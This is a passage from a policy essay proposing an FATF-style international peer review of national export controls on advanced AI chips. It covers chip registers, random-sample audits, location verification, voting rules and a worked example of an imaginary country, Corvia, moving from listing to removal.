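The fifth step gives each country a reason to help punish uncertified countries, which it would normally rather leave to others. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. A lax country could therefore no longer buy chips from a careful country's trading partner. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement is brittle, because if one of a few key markets left, others might follow.

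The import ban looks like the least practical part. A customs officer can't tell which country's data centre trained the model behind a piece of software. The export limit is easier to apply, since a few companies make nearly all the chips.

Certifying countries also protects trade secrets, because national regulators inspect the companies and foreign assessors mostly inspect the regulators. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but the country would have to impose any penalties itself.

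Other writers have argued more briefly for copying FATF. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, notes that FATF has grown from its G7 origins to 40 members, including China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Shankar doubts that its lists would carry over easily, because governments would have to align their AI policies before cutting off a country's access to AI. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats FATF as proof that standards need penalties, although the evidence that listing causes large losses is weaker than it assumes. The American think tank SCSP proposes that governments review one another's AI regulators, with market consequences for those that fall short.

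These proposals mostly concern the rules for AI developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models. A review of compute controls could be much narrower. It would check whether a country knows where its advanced chips are and who uses them, and whether it acts when something is wrong.

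### Who belongs and who gets reviewed

A review could start small, as the successful groups in Weber's experiment did, with the main chip suppliers (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) and two or three willing hubs such as Singapore and Malaysia. It could publish its first reports before admitting other countries.

The United Nations offers a wider forum. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 member states took part in its AI dialogue in July 2026, and a second session will follow in May 2027. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and a review of chip controls would be of little use without it. FATF's network avoids this problem because Taiwan belongs to its Asia-Pacific regional body as "Chinese Taipei".

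The members could choose whom to review by size, for example every country that imports more than 10,000 advanced chips a year. That would exempt most poor countries and focus reviews on the hubs, where most of the known leakage has occurred. Smugglers could then split orders among countries below the threshold, so the members would need to watch for sudden growth in imports there.

The United States would have to accept a review too, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has enforcement problems that would make it awkward to review Malaysia's inspectors while exempting its own. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that each year BIS carries out post-shipment checks on less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong. It also found that managers had not made sure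 that anyone had done the open checks the auditors examined. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring.

Whether China should take part in the reviews depends on what the controls are for. It could hardly assess controls meant to slow its companies down, but a treaty covering every country's chips would need its participation. Either way, members would worry about a large state steering the review, whether the chair was Chinese or American. *Credibility Gap* (2019), from the Washington think tank FDD, raised this concern about China when it was about to preside over FATF despite its weak record on financial crime.

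### A standard that host countries could accept

A minimum standard might contain five duties, each addressing a failure in the record so far.

- Exporters and resellers identify the real owner and user of each large order. False claims about users are at the centre of Singapore's prosecutions.
- Anyone who holds more than 1,000 advanced chips registers them and reports any transfer. Malaysia's trade minister said the country didn't know who was importing its chips.
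- Data centres identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and keep records of how much they use.
- The law punishes false declarations and missing records heavily enough to matter to a company that handles billions of dollars' worth of chips.
- Authorities answer another member's request for records within a fixed time, say 30 days. Singapore's police spent months asking for American help in the Megaspeed case.

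The duty on data centres comes from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed adapting banks' customer checks, with a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary cloud users. A customer could stay under the threshold by renting from several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

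But banking is an incomplete model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that financial rules work through banks, whereas a company that runs its own chips on site has no intermediary to check it. The register therefore has to cover chip owners as well as cloud providers.

None of these duties would stop data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies. Governments that want to limit this would have to negotiate the limits separately or keep using their own licences.

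Host countries would also want something in return. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that no binding AI regime will win broad support unless it also gives countries access to the technology. The paper cites a UN count of 118 countries that belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives, and warns that many developing countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. For chips, the obvious reward is faster licensing, which would have to start as soon as a country passed the review.

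### Measuring results

A review that counted prosecutions or inspections would encourage countries to produce more of them, as Ferwerda and colleagues' model of suspicion reports predicts. A better measure is the share of registered chips that assessors can find. The assessors, not the government, would choose which chips to look for.

Assessors can detect missing chips with a small random sample. If 5 per cent of a country's registered chips have gone missing and the assessors pick 59 at random, there is about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) that at least one of them is missing. Measuring the rate takes a larger sample. If 15 chips out of 300 are missing, the estimate is 5 per cent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. A sample that size could distinguish a country that loses 5 per cent from one that loses 20, but not from one that loses 4. Because smugglers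 tend to take whole shipments, the chips at a site are likely to be all present or all gone, so the sample would have to cover many sites.

A country could still score well by leaving chips off the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that inspectors must check that declarations are both true and complete. Completeness is easier to check because few companies supply chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry in which manufacturers report what they produce and sell, and inspectors compare those reports with factory, customs and data centre records. If suppliers have sold 240,000 chips to buyers in a country that has registered 180,000, its officials must account for the other 60,000.

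Officials might say that missing chips had broken down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At that rate, about 800 of 180,000 chips would need replacing each year, so a claim of 5,000 in one year would deserve a closer look.

Assessors could also pose as suspicious customers to test how companies respond, as Findley, Nielson and Sharman did with firms that set up companies. Governments would have to agree to this in advance, since it might otherwise break their fraud laws.

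### Evidence that assessors could check

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of checking chips, customers and uses, all of which governments could put in place within about a year. Seven suit a peer review particularly well.

| Evidence | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Smugglers can forge them |
| Visits to data centres | High | Invasive | Expensive, and hosts can stage them |
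| Remote video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive | Easier to fake than a visit |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register and secure storage |
| Timing a chip's signals | High | Not invasive | Works only when the chip is online |
| Stricter checks on buyers | Medium | Not invasive | Company data may be incomplete |
| Audits of computing power sold | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers can use several providers |

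The researchers based the ratings on their judgement, not on tests. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, also published in September 2026, is less confident about location checks. It finds that they could produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but that their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It also considers video inspections and sending chips in for inspection less robust than timing signals. Both reports favour combining automatic checks with physical visits.

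Visits have a mixed record. In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors allege that the conspirators filled a site with non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China, and that one conspirator posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Assessors would need to confirm that the equipment works and that the people showing them around are who they claim to be.

Visits may be cheap compared with the chips. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 a visit. That looks low for skilled inspectors who may have to travel abroad, but even ten times as much would be a tiny fraction of the chips' value. Staffing is a bigger constraint than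 cost. A million chips would need 840 visits a year, while BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on all controlled goods worldwide and has one officer for the whole of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald proposes accrediting private auditors, whom importers would have to hire. An auditor paid by the importer has a reason to be lenient, so a peer review would do better to assign auditors itself.

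Location checks are close to practical use. Researchers have built a simple version for Nvidia's H100. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia planned to offer its own feature first on Blackwell chips, through software that customers can choose to install. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers that time the signals.

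Nvidia's trade association told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking required by the Chip Security Act might be infeasible. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia privately told him it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has nothing in writing.

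Trust could be harder to build than the technology. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products, which Nvidia denies having. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that Nvidia fears losing overseas customers' trust. CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the timing servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A host country would probably trust an operator that answers to all members of the review more than one that answers only to Washington.

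Assessors can also learn a lot without a government's help. C4ADS, for instance, traced the ownership of a large chip importer. Such evidence matters because a review confined to declared sites could repeat the failure of nuclear inspectors in Iraq, who checked declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

A register of every large data centre would be sensitive because, if leaked, it could serve as a target list. Stauffacher describes strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 because they supported one side's military operations, with outages spreading to banks and transport in neighbouring countries. National authorities could keep the full register and show assessors only the entries they sample, and the published report could give only totals and percentages. Records of what customers do with their chips are even more sensitive, and assessors need only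 confirm that the data centre keeps them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against putting data centres in sensitive military facilities because verification there would be much harder.

### Who decides, and what a listing does

A compute review could leave less room for lobbying than FATF does by letting the assessors' rating stand unless two thirds of the members vote to change it. The World Trade Organization's rule is even stronger, since members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it. The compute review could also require the two thirds to include a majority of the chip-supplying countries and a majority of the host countries, so that neither group could dominate the vote.

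Weighting votes would be riskier. SCSP proposes giving states votes in proportion to the number of leading AI companies they host. Under that rule, the United States would decide almost every case about chips, and host countries would have little reason to distinguish the result from an American list. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a milder arrangement, which reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

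A graded list could have three levels:

1. Watch: the country receives a private warning and six months to fix the main problems.
2. Increased monitoring: the members publish an action plan, and large chip orders need individual approval from the supplying country.
3. Restricted: suppliers also cap the total number of chips they send to the country.

The levels need consequences, because disapproval alone soon stopped working in the Jena experiment, but these can be milder than a ban. For countries suspected of diversion, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* proposed cutting what one company could buy without a licence from 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to 200, with conditional access to more. Universities and hospitals rarely need more than 200, so a similar limit would protect most of them from penalties aimed at smugglers.

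A country would leave the list when it met published targets, and suppliers would restore its normal terms the same day. A listing would then be as easy to reverse as exclusion was in the laboratory experiments. FATF can't make its listings this easy to reverse because it doesn't control the banks.

Members could send inspectors, computer systems and training to countries that want to improve but can't afford to. Lei and colleagues' experiment suggests that this kind of aid helps most when the recipient is much poorer. Trager and colleagues describe a precedent in aviation. After an international audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. A recipient may respond to aid by cutting its own spending, so the plan could require it to hire one inspector for each one it receives. Donors may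 also wait for one another to pay. A levy on suppliers would avoid that, and by Grunewald's estimate, $2.50 a year for each chip would cover the inspections.

### One country from review to removal

Corvia, an imaginary middle-income country with a busy port, has a good law on chip exports but only four officials to enforce it. Suppliers report selling 240,000 advanced chips to buyers there, but Corvia's register lists 180,000.

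Five assessors from other countries visit in the fourth month. They choose 300 chips from the register across 40 sites and can't find 24 of them, or 8 per cent. That suggests about 14,400 registered chips are missing, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 9,000 to 20,000. Corvia's officials trace 45,000 of the 60,000 unregistered chips to data centres that had never registered, and can't explain the other 15,000. In all, about 29,400 chips are missing, or 12 per cent of those sold.

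The assessors rate Corvia's laws as good and its results as poor. Corvia's government argues that the suppliers' figures count chips that only passed through its port. The assessors accept this argument for shipments with proof of delivery elsewhere, but Corvia can produce hardly any such proof. In the eighth month the members uphold the rating, and Corvia gets a private warning.

Six months later Corvia has registered the 45,000 chips, but another 6,000 new imports have gone missing. The members publish an action plan and place Corvia under increased monitoring. The plan requires Corvia to register all new imports within a week, answer foreign requests within 30 days, and keep missing chips below 3 per cent. The 3 per cent limit covers only remaining chips and later imports, because Corvia can't recover those already gone. Other members send six inspectors for two years, and Corvia hires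 six of its own.

Large orders now take months to approve, and two foreign companies postpone data centres. The members let operators that accept regular inspections buy as before, which protects honest companies but eases the pressure on the government.

In the twenty-sixth month, assessors look for 1,000 chips and can't find 20 of them. The estimate of 2 per cent is precise enough to put the true rate below the 3 per cent target. With a sample of 300, the same estimate would not have ruled out a true rate above the target. Corvia also meets its other targets, and the members remove it two months later. Assessors return after a year to see whether the improvement has lasted.

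This could go wrong in several ways. Corvia's smugglers might move to a neighbouring country. Corvia's score would then improve, even though just as many chips would reach the barred buyer. Reviewing neighbouring countries at the same time would reveal this. The United States might exempt Corvia halfway through in return for a trade deal, and other listed countries would learn that lobbying Washington works better than hiring inspectors. If China threatened Corvia's exports, aid and faster licences might not be enough to keep Corvia in the scheme.

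A 28-month cycle is also too slow for urgent cases, so the members would need a way to inspect a site within days when a supplier or another country raised an alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections as a precedent. The convention lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but in its first 25 years none did, perhaps because such a demand amounts to an accusation. Letting the assessors start an urgent inspection themselves would avoid this problem.

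### Licences, suppliers and chips that report their location

Governments could try to control chips without any peer review.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by one country | Takes effect at once | Foreign governments have little say and may not help |
| Control by suppliers | Few companies to supervise | Suppliers lose sight of chips after resale |
| Location checks on chips | Cover many chips cheaply | Don't show who is using a chip |
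| Peer review | Tests and helps national enforcement | Slow, and needs governments' consent |

The United States could expand its unilateral licensing. Digital Watch's *AI chips exports face tighter US oversight under new proposal* describes a plan to require American approval for overseas purchases of AI chips, with closer scrutiny of larger orders. BIS would have more applications to examine and would still depend on foreign police to find out where the chips went.

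Suppliers sell partly through a few large distributors, which resell chips to many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips. Stricter liability would make them more careful, but they still couldn't search a warehouse in another country.

Location checks don't depend on honest customs officers, but someone still has to investigate when a chip stops responding. That takes an inspector who can enter the building and a prosecutor willing to bring a case, and a peer review would test whether a country has both.

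At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous monitoring of how declared sites use their chips. If inspectors couldn't rule out prohibited uses, owners would have to switch the chips off. Continuous monitoring would reveal far more than a periodic review, but few governments would accept these terms unless they already feared advanced AI more than they valued the computing power.

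Chatham House argues that developers will get round any single point of control, so governments need several layers. A workable combination against smuggling would be suppliers' records to show where chips should be, location checks to flag those that have moved, and a peer review to find out whether national authorities respond. The United States could keep its licence requirements for countries that refuse to take part in the review, provided it relaxes them for countries that pass.
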